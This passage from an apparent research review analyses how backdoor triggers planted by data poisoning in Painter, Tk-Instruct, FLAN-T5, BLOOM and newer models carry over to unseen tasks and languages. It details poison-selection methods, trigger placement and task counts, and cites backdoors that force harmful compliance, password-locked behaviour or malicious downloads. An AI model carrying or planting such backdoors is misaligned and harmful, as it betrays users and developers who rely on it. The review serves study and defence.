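| 10% of the collection, all poisoned | 18.28 → 16.89 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.63 → 0.63 |

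The trigger had no effect on the unseen task in the first and third models. In the second, it lowered the score by 0.07, but the score stayed above the original Painter's 0.73. Semantic segmentation scores changed by at most 0.01 in each model. The researchers say the backdoor failed on these two tasks.

They consider the attack successful on the others, but much of the damage occurred without the trigger. In the third model, for example, the relative distance error was 0.37 on clean photographs, more than four times that of the original model, and adding the green square did not increase it. The same model's 14% degradation on the unseen task was also unrelated to the trigger. Every colorization example in that run contained the square and an all-green answer, so the training lacked the clean examples that Clarke and colleagues found a backdoor may need.

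The researchers also write that more colorization data made the backdoor work better. On distance estimation, the error with the trigger present rose from 0.17 in the first model to 0.24 in the second, which had more of this data, but most of that increase also appears on clean photographs. On low-light enhancement, the trigger did less harm in the second model.

### How much harm the green square does by itself

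Abad and colleagues do not report how the original Painter performs on photographs with the green square, so their degradation figures include whatever harm the square does on its own.

For three of the tasks, the other backdoored models fill this gap fairly well. The low-light model had no poisoned examples of segmentation, and the green square in the corner did not change its scores on semantic segmentation and single object segmentation, or its relative distance error. The square evidently does not disturb these tasks much, so the fall to 0.02 on the unseen task in the segmentation-poisoned model must come almost entirely from the backdoor, which makes this the most convincing result in the study.

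The restoration tasks offer no such comparison, because the trigger lowered their scores in every model with one poisoned task. Some of that loss could be simple copying. Suppose a model restores a photograph perfectly but leaves the green square in its output, and the square covers a tenth of the area. If the squared difference between green and the true colours averages a quarter of the maximum, the mean squared error over the whole picture is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the maximum, and

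PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.025) ≈ 16

The low-light model's denoising score with the trigger was 16.19. The quarter is an assumption, and the effect would be much smaller if "10% of the input size" refers to the square's width instead of its area. Even so, a drop of this size on a restoration task is not good evidence that a backdoor has spread.

The denoising scores are also doubtful because the unaltered model did much worse than in an earlier test. Wang and colleagues reported a PSNR of 38.88 and an SSIM of 0.954 for Painter, whereas Abad and colleagues measured 22.89 and 0.20 for the unaltered model on the same dataset. SSIM measures structural similarity and has a maximum of 1. The two groups' scores for low-light enhancement and distance estimation are much closer, so something in the later denoising test was probably different or had gone wrong before any attack began. Its figures for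 how much the attack degraded denoising therefore deserve little weight.

### One unseen task, close to the poisoned one

The claim that the backdoor reaches unseen tasks depends entirely on single object segmentation. Three of Painter's eight training datasets were for some form of segmentation, and Wang and colleagues drew more than half of the training examples from them. They also tested how well Painter segmented unfamiliar kinds of objects, using the same collection that Abad and colleagues later used as the out-of-domain test.

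One could fairly describe the positive result as a backdoor that carried over from one kind of segmentation to another. The trigger failed to reach the unseen task in all eight models where the poison was only in tasks less like it. Five of these models had poisoned low-light enhancement, deraining or both, and the other three had poisoned colorization.

Abad and colleagues used colorization, which was new to Painter, only as a task to poison. With the data they already had, they could have run a more distant test by poisoning segmentation, giving the model an example pair for colorization and checking whether the green square spoiled the result. This test would require the original model to colour photographs from an example to some extent, because otherwise there would be no performance for the backdoor to reduce.

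The researchers also measure success indirectly, by how far the output is from the correct answer rather than how close it is to the all-green picture the attacker wants. An overlap of 0.00 on single object segmentation could come from a green picture, a black one or one that marks the wrong object. The model with the 13-fold distance error scored 0.31 on semantic segmentation with the trigger present. An all-green picture could not achieve that score, because a single colour assigns the whole photograph to one category. The model must therefore have kept segmenting at least some photographs despite the trigger, although the 37% degradation counts as a successful attack under the suggested threshold.

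For distance estimation, the score for a perfect attack would even depend on the room in the photograph. Painter converts the average of the three colour channels into a distance. Pure green has the values 0, 255 and 0, which average 85, so an all-green output would put every pixel at 3.3 metres. The relative error would be about 120% for a surface 1.5 metres away and close to zero for one at 3.3 metres.

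A better measure would count the triggered outputs that are green to within some tolerance. Like an attack success rate, it would work the same way for all six tasks. A ruined picture harms the user whatever its colour, but separating green outputs from other ruined ones would help show whether the model has learned a general rule linking the square to green or has merely become unreliable when the square is present.

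### Later tests in other kinds of model

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Abad's publication list, which includes papers from 2025, still describes this paper as a 2024 preprint. There also seems to be no later study outside text that plants a backdoor in an in-context model's weights and then tests it on a task absent from training. Researchers have tested several other kinds of carry-over, some of which are easy to confuse with this one.

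Much of the later work concerns vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes a backdoor trained on captions for one collection of photographs and tested on captions for others, so the task stays the same. *VL-Trojan* (2024) comes closer to in-context learning because it attacks models that can work from a few examples in the prompt. It reports that its backdoor outperformed earlier ones in that setting. Its poison goes into the data for instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Few-shot prompts test whether such a backdoor survives a different style of prompting, which is less demanding than testing whether it reaches a new task. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attack methods, plants backdoors in both captioning and question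 answering. It found that when an attack combines a text trigger with an image trigger, the model usually learns to react to the text and largely ignores the image. Painter has no text input, so its results may not predict how an image patch behaves in a model that also takes text instructions.

Other studies test whether a backdoor can produce outputs that were missing from the poisoned data. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) does this with labels that did not appear in the backdoor training. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), the attacker can make a new trigger for a new output after the poisoning. The attack success rate was 97.3% for pairs of trigger and output seen in training and 92.0% for unseen pairs, where an earlier method achieved at most 49.7%. The backdoor generalised well, but to new outputs within a familiar task.

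Some segmentation models also take prompts, but the prompt specifies which object to mark, not which task to do. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports success rates of at least 90.8% for three attacks on the Segment Anything Model, a widely used model of this type. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) reports that an attack on the model's successor for video, with the trigger in a random place, succeeded 95.4% of the time when the user clicked on a point, 88.5% when the user drew a box and 47.6% when the user supplied a full outline of the object. The paper attributes the difference to boxes and outlines guiding the model more strongly, which makes it harder for the backdoor to override the request. A more informative example pair might likewise weaken the trigger in Painter, but this is only an analogy.

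Robot control would be a natural place to look for carry-over, because one model learns dozens of tasks from demonstrations and takes its instructions in words. The usual benchmark, LIBERO, has suites of ten simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. However, backdoor studies in robot control tend to poison every task. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses five malicious demonstrations per task and *SilentDrift* (2026) uses one, so neither leaves a clean task on which to test for spread. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) collected only five target demonstrations for a whole suite and tested the trigger on all ten tasks. If each demonstration belongs to a single task, at least five tasks had none, and success on those tasks would show that the trigger can reach trained but unpoisoned tasks. It would not show that the trigger can reach unseen tasks, because the model learns all ten from clean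 demonstrations.

In-context models for tables use example rows in the prompt to predict a missing value in a new row. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), ten poisoned rows among 2,000 gave average attack success rates of 95.9% on TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% on TabICL. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) alters the example rows to change the predictions for rows the attacker has chosen. Both attacks poison the prompt, as ICLAttack does for text, and leave the weights unchanged. The attack in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also leaves the weights unchanged, but falsifies the rewards that an agent receives while it learns a new task from experience.

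## Can poison in a few text tasks reach text tasks held out of training?

The image study had only one unseen task, and it closely resembled the poisoned one. Text allows a broader test because researchers have collected hundreds of text tasks in a common format and can hold out whole categories. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran such a test and found that a trigger could ruin a model's answers on many kinds of held-out task, but only if the attacker had poisoned enough of the training tasks.

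Their attacker has less power than the one in the image study. This attacker contributes 50 to 500 examples to a public instruction-tuning dataset and never touches the model's weights. A developer later trains on the whole dataset without knowing about the poison. The researchers modelled this with Tk-Instruct, a version of Google's open language model T5 trained on a public collection of tasks called Super-NaturalInstructions. Each prompt gave a definition of the task and two worked examples, and the attacker altered neither.

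### Turning a name into praise

In the first experiment, Wan and colleagues trained models on ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each. Five datasets covered sentiment and five covered toxic or abusive language. They poisoned three of the sentiment datasets and two of the toxicity datasets. The trigger was the name "James Bond". Every poisoned example paired a text containing the name with the favourable label, such as "positive" for a review or "not toxic" for a comment.

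The researchers then took unfavourable examples from thirteen held-out datasets and replaced names in them with "James Bond". Four of the datasets were for classifying sentiment, and nine were for detecting hate speech, threats, obscenity and similar abuse. Models with 3 and 11 billion parameters gave the favourable label to nearly 100% of the examples on average, while their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Other phrases also worked, including "this talentless actor", which the model learned to treat as praise. When the researchers reversed the attack so that "James Bond" would trigger the unfavourable label, the misclassification rate was 81%.

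To choose the poisoned texts, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a much simpler model, which gives every word or phrase a weight and adds the weights up. Let *s* be the total for a text, where a positive total means a favourable verdict, and let *n* be the number of times the trigger occurs. If the text has the label "positive", one training step raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

*n* ÷ (1 + e^*s*)

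A hostile text with *s* = −2 and three mentions of the trigger gives 2.64, while a friendly text with *s* = 2 and one mention gives 0.12. The best poison is therefore a hostile text that repeats the trigger and has the wrong label. With 100 such examples, the 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was 92.8%. Correct labels would help the poison get past a person checking the data, but they made the attack weaker. With correct labels, the misclassification rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400.

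The choice of texts also affected the backdoor, which could work well on one group of held-out tasks and poorly on another. With randomly chosen texts and wrong labels, it worked on 83.8% of examples from the held-out sentiment datasets but only 37.7% from the toxicity datasets. With texts chosen with the formula's help, it worked on 69.2% and 70.7%, respectively. These figures are lower than the 92.8% above, so they probably come from another model or training run.

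All thirteen held-out tasks are fairly easy targets because the attack shifts the answer in the same direction in each, from bad to good. A model that has learned to treat "James Bond" as overwhelming evidence of something good can do the same with a product review, a tweet or a possible threat. The model had also seen the trigger in both sentiment and toxicity tasks during training. Two of the training datasets were for judging whether comments were toxic or insulting, and two of the held-out datasets were for making the same judgments about a different collection of comments. If the researchers had held out whole clusters of similar tasks, none of the thirteen would have counted as unseen. A harder test would poison only sentiment datasets and check whether the name also made the model classify threats as harmless.

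### Breaking any task

A trigger that means "positive" doesn't much help an attacker who wants to spoil translations or summaries. So for their second experiment, Wan and colleagues needed an output that the model could give in any task, just as Painter could paint an all-green picture whatever the user asked for. They tried a random word from the model's vocabulary and, separately, the trigger phrase itself. For example, a poisoned question about how often a music society awards a prize had "James Bond" as its answer.

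The experiment used 756 training tasks and 119 held-out tasks. The researchers held out whole categories, such as title generation and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), so the experiment meets the stricter standard for an unseen task. They scored some tasks by exact match with the reference answer and others by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference wording the output contains in the same order. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

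The researchers measured damage as the drop in a model's score after they inserted the trigger into the test inputs. Unlike the image study, this one also reports the drop for a clean model, which lost some points partly because the reference answers stayed the same. For example, if the reference summary names a politician but the altered article names James Bond, even a correct summary of the article will match the reference less well.

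The trigger lowered the poisoned models' scores substantially more than the clean model's. In question rewriting, the score fell by almost 70 points. Averaged over all settings, the drop was 39.3 points when the poisoned answers repeated the trigger and 20.0 when they were random words. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.24. The paper reports damage on "hundreds" of held-out tasks, but there were 119 held-out tasks.

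The attacker had taught the models to repeat "James Bond", but with the trigger present they often produced a single character or nothing at all. Their outputs averaged 2.0 characters, compared with 27.3 for the clean model. Since "James Bond" is ten characters long, at most 20% of the outputs could have contained it. An attack success rate that counted only the intended answer would therefore have been no higher, even though the answers were useless to the user.

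### How many tasks the attacker must poison

Wan and colleagues also kept the amount of poison fixed at 756 examples and changed the number of tasks that contained it.

| Poisoned tasks | Poisoned examples per task | Average drop on held-out tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the run |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the run |

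With all the poison in two tasks, the trigger did hardly more harm than it did to a clean model. With 36 poisoned tasks, under 5% of the training tasks, it removed nearly all of a typical score. With 18, the results ranged from no effect to almost the full effect, so a single training run with about that many poisoned tasks could suggest either that the poison reaches held-out tasks or that it doesn't.

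The number of examples per task mattered much less. Five in each poisoned task still caused an average drop of 38.8 points. If that test poisoned 36 tasks, the total was 180 examples. The abstract's figure of "as few as 100" examples applies most clearly to the first experiment. In the second, an attacker needs access to many different tasks more than a large number of poisoned examples. Getting that access is realistic where a public collection accepts contributions from anyone, but harder where each task comes from a separate, trusted source.

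A developer who trains on such a collection can partly protect the model by stopping training early or removing suspicious examples. Stopping early helps because the poisoned examples are unusual, so the model takes longer to learn them than ordinary ones. In the first experiment, the trigger worked 21.4% of the time after two passes through the data, compared with 92.8% after ten, though stopping early lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Wan and colleagues also used a partly trained model to find the examples with the highest loss. Removing the top 6.3% eliminated half of the poison, and retraining on the rest reduced the misclassification rate to 35.2%. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that the same method would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poison. Both measures require control over the training, which someone who downloads the finished model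 does not have.

### When the instruction is the trigger

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) put the trigger in the instruction and left the rest of each example unchanged. The usual instruction for film reviews asked whether the review was positive. In 69 of 6,920 training examples, the researchers replaced it with "Please read these reviews and write down your honest opinion about each one." The labels remained correct, so the new instruction looks like an ordinary rewording.

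Xu and colleagues poisoned FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, by altering the instructions in four classification datasets. Their attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, compared with 46.0% for the best method that altered the text instead. When the trigger was "I watched this 3D movie", a sentence Zhao and colleagues later used in ICLAttack, the attack succeeded 21.2% of the time if the sentence was inserted into the text and 65.6% if it replaced the instruction. Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models give more weight to instructions than to the text that follows.

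Xu and colleagues then tested the poisoned models on fifteen other datasets without further training. Five covered textual entailment, four sentence understanding, two pronoun reference, two sentiment, one word senses and one news topics. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the label from the poisoned dataset, even if that label made no sense in the new task. The researchers chart the success rates by type of task and describe them as high.

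This differs in kind from the carry-over in Wan and colleagues' second experiment. The attacker's label stays fixed, and the trigger may force it into a task where it does not belong. A backdoor from the film-review dataset can make the model answer "Yes" to an entailment question whose correct answer is "No", which a user might not notice. A backdoor from the question-sorting dataset makes the model answer "Abbreviation", which would look absurd in most other tasks. The absurd answer is stronger evidence that the backdoor reached the new task, however, because even a clean model says "Yes" to many entailment questions.

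The transfer test may also not show whether the backdoor can override a clear request for another task. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger replaced the normal instruction. If it also replaced the instruction in the transfer test, the prompt no longer specified a task, and the model had little except the trigger to indicate what to output. That result would show only a strong link between an instruction and a label. FLAN-T5 had also learned many tasks before the attack, so the fifteen datasets, though absent from the poisoned training, were not necessarily new to the model.

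Xu and colleagues report a second result as transfer. They used the instruction written for film reviews to poison the other three datasets, and it worked about as well as instructions written for those datasets. This saves the attacker some effort, but every dataset tested contained poison, so the result doesn't show whether the backdoor reaches unpoisoned tasks.

The position of the trigger also determines who can use it. If a shop uses the model to sort customer reviews, a customer can type "James Bond" into a review but normally cannot change the staff's instruction. An attacker would have to persuade the staff to adopt the poisoned instruction, perhaps by publishing it as a recommended prompt for the model. A backdoor triggered by the instruction is more dangerous in services where strangers write the whole prompt.

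### The same task with different subject matter

Many tests of transfer keep the task the same and change only the subject of the text. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) poisoned film reviews from SST2 and also tested on longer reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. Every prompt asked whether the review was positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive SST2 reviews, 181 in all, and left the labels correct. They ran most of their tests on the smallest FLAN-T5 model, which has 80 million parameters.

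The table gives the attack success rate when the trigger was in the same position in training and testing.

| Position of the trigger | SST2 (poisoned) | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the review | 99% | 73% | 85% | 77% |
| Start of the review | 93% | 67% | 60% | 83% |
| After the tenth word | 85% | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| Random place | 64% | 17% | 13% | 16% |

A model trained on the same reviews without poison gave the attacker's label in 3 to 10% of cases when the trigger was at the end, so the high rates come almost entirely from the backdoor. Similarity of subject does not explain why the rates differ between datasets. IMDB also contains film reviews, yet it had the lowest rate of the three unpoisoned datasets when the trigger was at the end.

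In the last row, where the trigger was in a random place, the backdoor still worked on nearly two thirds of the reviews from the poisoned dataset but on almost none of the others. A researcher who tested only the poisoned dataset would have greatly overestimated the backdoor's reach. This weakness may be specific to poison with correct labels. In another test, Raghuram and colleagues mislabeled only 20 reviews from IMDB and Yelp and put a trigger at the end of each. The attack succeeded on 100% of the reviews in all four datasets, two of which contained no poison.

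These results are closer to the tests of new prompt wording than to a test on unseen tasks, because the question never changed. They do show that a backdoor can fail to carry over even when the task stays the same, which gives us less reason to assume it would work on a different task.

### The same request in another language

Transfer across languages is harder, because the words of both the request and the trigger change. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on instructions in twelve languages. They poisoned 20% of the examples in one or two languages and kept the other languages clean. The trigger was the sentence "I like this topic.", translated into the language they were testing. For the attack to work in a clean language, the model had to produce the attacker's output in response to a sentence it had never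 seen in a poisoned example.

When only one language was poisoned, the backdoor transferred unevenly to the others. Poisoning Chinese gave a success rate above 50% in English and Vietnamese when the attacker's output was a fixed insult in English. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese together raised the average success rate over all twelve languages to 71.3%, with more than 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Similarly, in Tk-Instruct, spreading the poison over more tasks improved transfer. However, adding a second language also doubled the amount of poison.

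The attacker's choice of output also mattered here, as refusals in English transferred better than refusals in the language of the request. An English refusal is a fixed phrase that the model can reuse for requests in any language, whereas refusing in Vietnamese requires it to adapt what it learned from refusals in Spanish or Indonesian.

German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai were generally the most resistant languages. He et al. attribute this to their absence from BLOOM's pretraining data. That probably explains part of the pattern, but the attack's success rate in Russian was still above 98% in the insult test, so being absent from pretraining does not make a language safe.

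The attack worked more often on OpenAI's models. After training on poisoned Chinese data, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the attacker's refusal in 88.7% of triggered cases, averaged over the twelve languages, and GPT-4o did so in 99.7%. The researchers fine-tuned these models on Chinese data alone, whereas BLOOM had also received 5,000 clean examples in each of the other languages. Such examples might have confined the backdoor to Chinese in the OpenAI models.

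A later attempt to repeat the experiment found no transfer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes its own experiments, used three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and instructions in English, Chinese and French. The attack was meant to make the models mention McDonald's. Its success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, poisoning method, poisoned language and unpoisoned test language.

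The survey contrasts this with the rates above 90% in the original study and suggests that small models lack the necessary multilingual ability. But the comparison is unfair, because the new test poisoned only one language at a time and half as large a share of its examples. It also used the insertion of a brand name, which He and colleagues had found hard to transfer from a single language. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoor from English data worked on only about 1% of *English* inputs, so there was almost no backdoor to transfer. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) does find transfer between languages, with an effect that differs between model architectures.

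These results mean that a clean dataset in the user's own language does not sufficiently protect someone who relies on a downloaded model if other languages in the training data came from less careful sources. The results are weaker evidence about unseen tasks, because the models learned to follow instructions in every language that BLOOM was tested on, and the attacker wanted the same kind of response throughout.

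### Tests on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Wan and colleagues' stricter test on a current language model, planting a trigger in some tasks and holding out whole task categories. Recent papers use "generalizable" in other senses. *GREAT* (2025), for example, studies whether a backdoor responds to triggers absent from the poisoned data, not whether it reaches new tasks.

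The closest recent experiment used no trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained twelve open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Yi families on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples of a creative writing task, such as composing a poem from a title. The poisoned answers mentioned something the attacker chose, such as a particular year or country. The researchers wanted the model to mention it whenever a user requested that kind of writing, but not otherwise.

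The poison rarely spread beyond the poem task. On that task, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average over all models and settings. On 50 other tasks held out of training, it appeared in 0.47% of outputs on average and in no more than 6.6% in any one setting. The clean models never mentioned it on those tasks.

This agrees with the failure of the trigger in Tk-Instruct when all the poison was in two tasks. It is only indirect support, because a prompt for an unrelated task contained no cue from the poisoned examples, and a trigger would supply one. However, Sun and colleagues cite 2026 work by Chaudhari and colleagues in which harmful patterns planted in a model's written reasoning did transfer to unrelated kinds of task.

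### Are larger models still more exposed?

Wan and colleagues warned in 2023 that larger models were easier to poison, but only their first experiment supports this. With 100 mislabelled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified held-out texts more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. Its rate was already near 100%, so the 11-billion-parameter model differed little. The second experiment used more varied tasks that were further from the poison, and there the largest model was more robust. The trigger lowered its score by 25.0 points on average, compared with 36.9 for the smallest model.

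Transfer between languages shows the opposite trend. He and colleagues found that it became stronger as BLOOM grew from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and that it was stronger in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5-turbo. Better knowledge of the languages may be the real cause, since a model cannot recognise a translated trigger in a language it barely knows.

Newer comparisons show no consistent effect of model size, though none measures a trigger on held-out tasks. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the average success rate on the poisoned task was 41.6% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 25.9% for Mistral-7B and 47.6% for the largest model, a Qwen with 32 billion. The survey's experiments on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters found no clear trend with size for two kinds of poisoning.

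Another of the survey's tests shows that a larger model can spread a behaviour too widely to suit the attacker. The researchers trained agents on equal numbers of clean examples and poisoned ones, in which a trigger phrase led to a malicious download. All the models attempted the download every time the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model attempted it in only 5% of cases, but the models with 3 and 4 billion parameters did so in 70 to 100%, so an ordinary test would have exposed them at once.

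## Why does a trigger carry over to some tasks and not others?

Poisoned training data usually don't specify what the trigger should do in other tasks. Suppose every triggered example belongs to task A. The model can learn to produce the attacker's output whenever the trigger appears, or only when it appears in task A. Both rules fit the training data perfectly because they differ only on triggered inputs from other tasks, which the data don't include.

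### A toy example

Let *T* be 1 when the input contains the trigger and 0 when it doesn't. Let *A* be 1 when the prompt asks for task A and 0 when it asks for task B. The model computes a score *s* and gives the attacker's output with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*s*). Three models could learn these scores:

- Trigger alone: *s* = −5 + 10*T*
- Trigger with task A: *s* = −5 + 10(*T* × *A*)
- Mixture: *s* = −5 + 5*T* + 5(*T* × *A*)

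The table shows how often each model gives the attacker's output.

| Input | Output in the training data | Trigger alone | Trigger with task A | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, clean | Normal | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Task A, triggered | Attacker's | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Task B, clean | Normal | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Task B, triggered | No examples | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50% |

No test on the first three kinds of input can distinguish these models. If the weights on *T* and *T* × *A* both start at zero, ordinary training produces a mixture, because the two have the same value in every training example and each step changes their weights equally. Real networks don't start out balanced in this way, and whichever feature a network already represents more strongly will account for more of the learned response. The same poisoned data can therefore produce a backdoor that carries over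 to other tasks in one model but not in another.

Whether the backdoor carries over from task A depends on the outputs of triggered task B examples in training. If the outputs are normal, each example adds about 5.0 to the loss of a model that responds to the trigger alone (*T*), and 0.007 to the loss of one that also requires task A (*T* × *A*). Training then shifts the weight from *T* to *T* × *A*, and the backdoor stays in task A. Triggered task B examples with the attacker's output shift the weight toward *T*.

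Syros and colleagues confined a backdoor by training coding models to react to the trigger only when a particular tool was also available. Abad and colleagues also wanted their single-task backdoors in Painter to stay within one task, but they retrained each model only on that task's data, which included no examples that would teach it to ignore the green square in other tasks.

Wan and colleagues found that their formula based on word weights was surprisingly effective for choosing poisoned texts, which suggests that language models treat a trigger at least partly as an added weight. But the formula covers only favourable and unfavourable verdicts, so it doesn't explain how a trigger could ruin both a translation and a title.

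### The backdoor as one more task

Abad and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is an additional task for Painter. If so, the green square selects that task, much as an example pair would. Painter should then produce green pictures whenever the square is present, whatever the user asks for, and it should matter little which task the attacker poisoned.

How far the trigger spread depended on which task was poisoned. It spread much further from segmentation than from deraining. To test this directly, the researchers poisoned colorization, and the trigger failed on both kinds of segmentation.

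They attribute this failure to the large part that segmentation played in Painter's original training, which they think makes it harder to disturb. They also use the size of the segmentation dataset to explain why poison in that task spreads so well. Dataset size alone does not explain which tasks are hard to disturb, because distance estimation was among the tasks that suffered most even though it had about 24,000 training examples, compared with 20,000 for semantic segmentation.

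The explanation could still hold if the model paints green only when it sees both the square and a suitable context. This is the same as the combined rule from the toy example, and it doesn't predict which contexts are suitable.

### Features shared between similar tasks

Abad and colleagues propose that a backdoor spreads for the same reason in-context learning works. A model can attempt a new task because the task resembles familiar ones, so a behaviour learned in one task may appear in others that use the same internal features. Semantic segmentation and single object segmentation both require the model to find the outlines of objects, which would explain the study's clearest case of carry-over. The researchers suggest that distance estimation relies on information about what each region shows. They think the dependence runs in both directions, but they did not test this by poisoning distance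 estimation.

This explanation fits the image results better than the idea of an extra task. But no one measured how similar the tasks were before the attack, so it is easy to call two tasks similar once a trigger has carried over between them. Abad and colleagues provide one piece of independent evidence, which counts against the explanation. Retraining on poisoned deraining or low-light data slightly improved clean performance on single object segmentation, which they took as a sign that the tasks have something in common, but the trigger had no effect on segmentation in those models.

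Raghuram and colleagues got uneven results on different collections of reviews, which suggests that in text, too, what looks similar to a person may not be similar inside the model.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, measured similarity inside the model, although they studied removing backdoors, not how backdoors spread to new tasks. They worked with six language models containing up to eight backdoors each, every one with its own trigger of three rare words. One backdoor made the model switch to French, another made it write in capitals, and another made it output "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked.

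In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did training on the triggers for capitals and lower case. An equal amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

To see why, Bouger and colleagues recorded how much each part of the network changed its output on triggered text. They compared the changes that removed the French backdoor directly with the changes from training on another trigger, and added up the differences to get a distance. When this distance was small, the French backdoor usually stopped working. Across all the backdoors, the average rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold and then dropped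 sharply. A similar threshold could explain why the image study contains so many near-total effects and so many null results, but no one has measured such distances in Painter.

The correlation is strong evidence that different backdoors can share parts of a network. But all the triggers consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern. Every backdoor also acted on the same task, continuing a passage of web text, so the experiment does not show that these shared parts carry a trigger from one task to another.

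### Overriding the task in the prompt

A trigger might instead interfere with the model's record of what the user asked for. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found that a language model condenses the worked examples in a prompt into a task vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the task. When they copied this vector into the model as it processed a new input without any examples, the model performed the task.

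In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) traced information about the task in a prompt to a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They combined the heads' outputs into a "function vector". Adding this vector in a model's middle layers could make the model perform the task in contexts quite unlike the original prompt. The vectors often contained information about the kind of output the task requires, but that information alone was not enough to reproduce the task.

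These findings suggest a simple mechanism for a task-agnostic backdoor. If the trigger replaces or overwhelms the task vector, the model can no longer identify the task the user requested, whatever it was. Such a trigger should also work on unseen tasks, because the model infers those from the prompt too.

Neither study examined a poisoned model, so how the trigger carries over remains conjecture. The outputs of poisoned models give only indirect hints. Tk-Instruct's outputs of a character or two suggest that the trigger makes the model lose its task rather than switch to another. In Painter, however, the trigger ruined one model's distance estimates but not all of its segmentation. A trigger that erased the request altogether should have ruined both.

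### What circuit studies show

Researchers have begun to trace triggers through the components of language models. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied GAPERON, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers deliberately put two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. Each backdoor has a trigger of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

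For each trigger, the researchers made ten fake versions of the same length. They ran a model on an English passage followed by a fake trigger and replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on passages with the real trigger. If the first word of the French or German continuation became more probable, that head carried information about the trigger. They ranked the heads by this effect and compared the top ten for each trigger. A second test, without any trigger, found the heads that make the model continue in French when the passage is already in French.

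The French and German triggers shared three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. (The paper reports these overlaps as Jaccard indices of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.43, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists.) Each trigger also shared three to six heads with the ordinary processing of its language. One would expect almost no overlap by chance. The models had evidently attached the triggers to components they already used to choose a language.

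The shared heads responded differently to the two triggers. In the head with the most overlap, the French trigger's output resembled that of ordinary French text, and the German trigger's resembled that of German text. Switching off the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that GAPERON's large amount of French training data gave it other mechanisms for French.

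These results cover two triggers and two output languages but only one task, continuing a passage. They don't show whether the French trigger would use the same heads during translation or question answering. If a model chooses its output language through the same heads in every task, a trigger that controls those heads should carry over widely, which is a reasonable prediction that the study didn't test.

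Lasnier and colleagues also found that information about the trigger forms within the first quarter of the network, while function vectors have their strongest effects in the middle layers. A trigger could therefore affect the model before its representation of the task is complete, although the two findings come from different models.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared backdoors in different tasks using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They made several backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and looked for the features that changed most between the clean model and each backdoored one on the same triggered prompts. Five features recurred in at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. One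 of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked its normal behaviour behind a password, and one made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".

The researchers then changed these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor in sentiment classification and by 79% for a backdoor that gives unsafe advice to users in certain countries. Amplifying a different feature produced the sentiment backdoor's output on 89% of prompts with no trigger. The features therefore help cause the behaviour, at least in these models.

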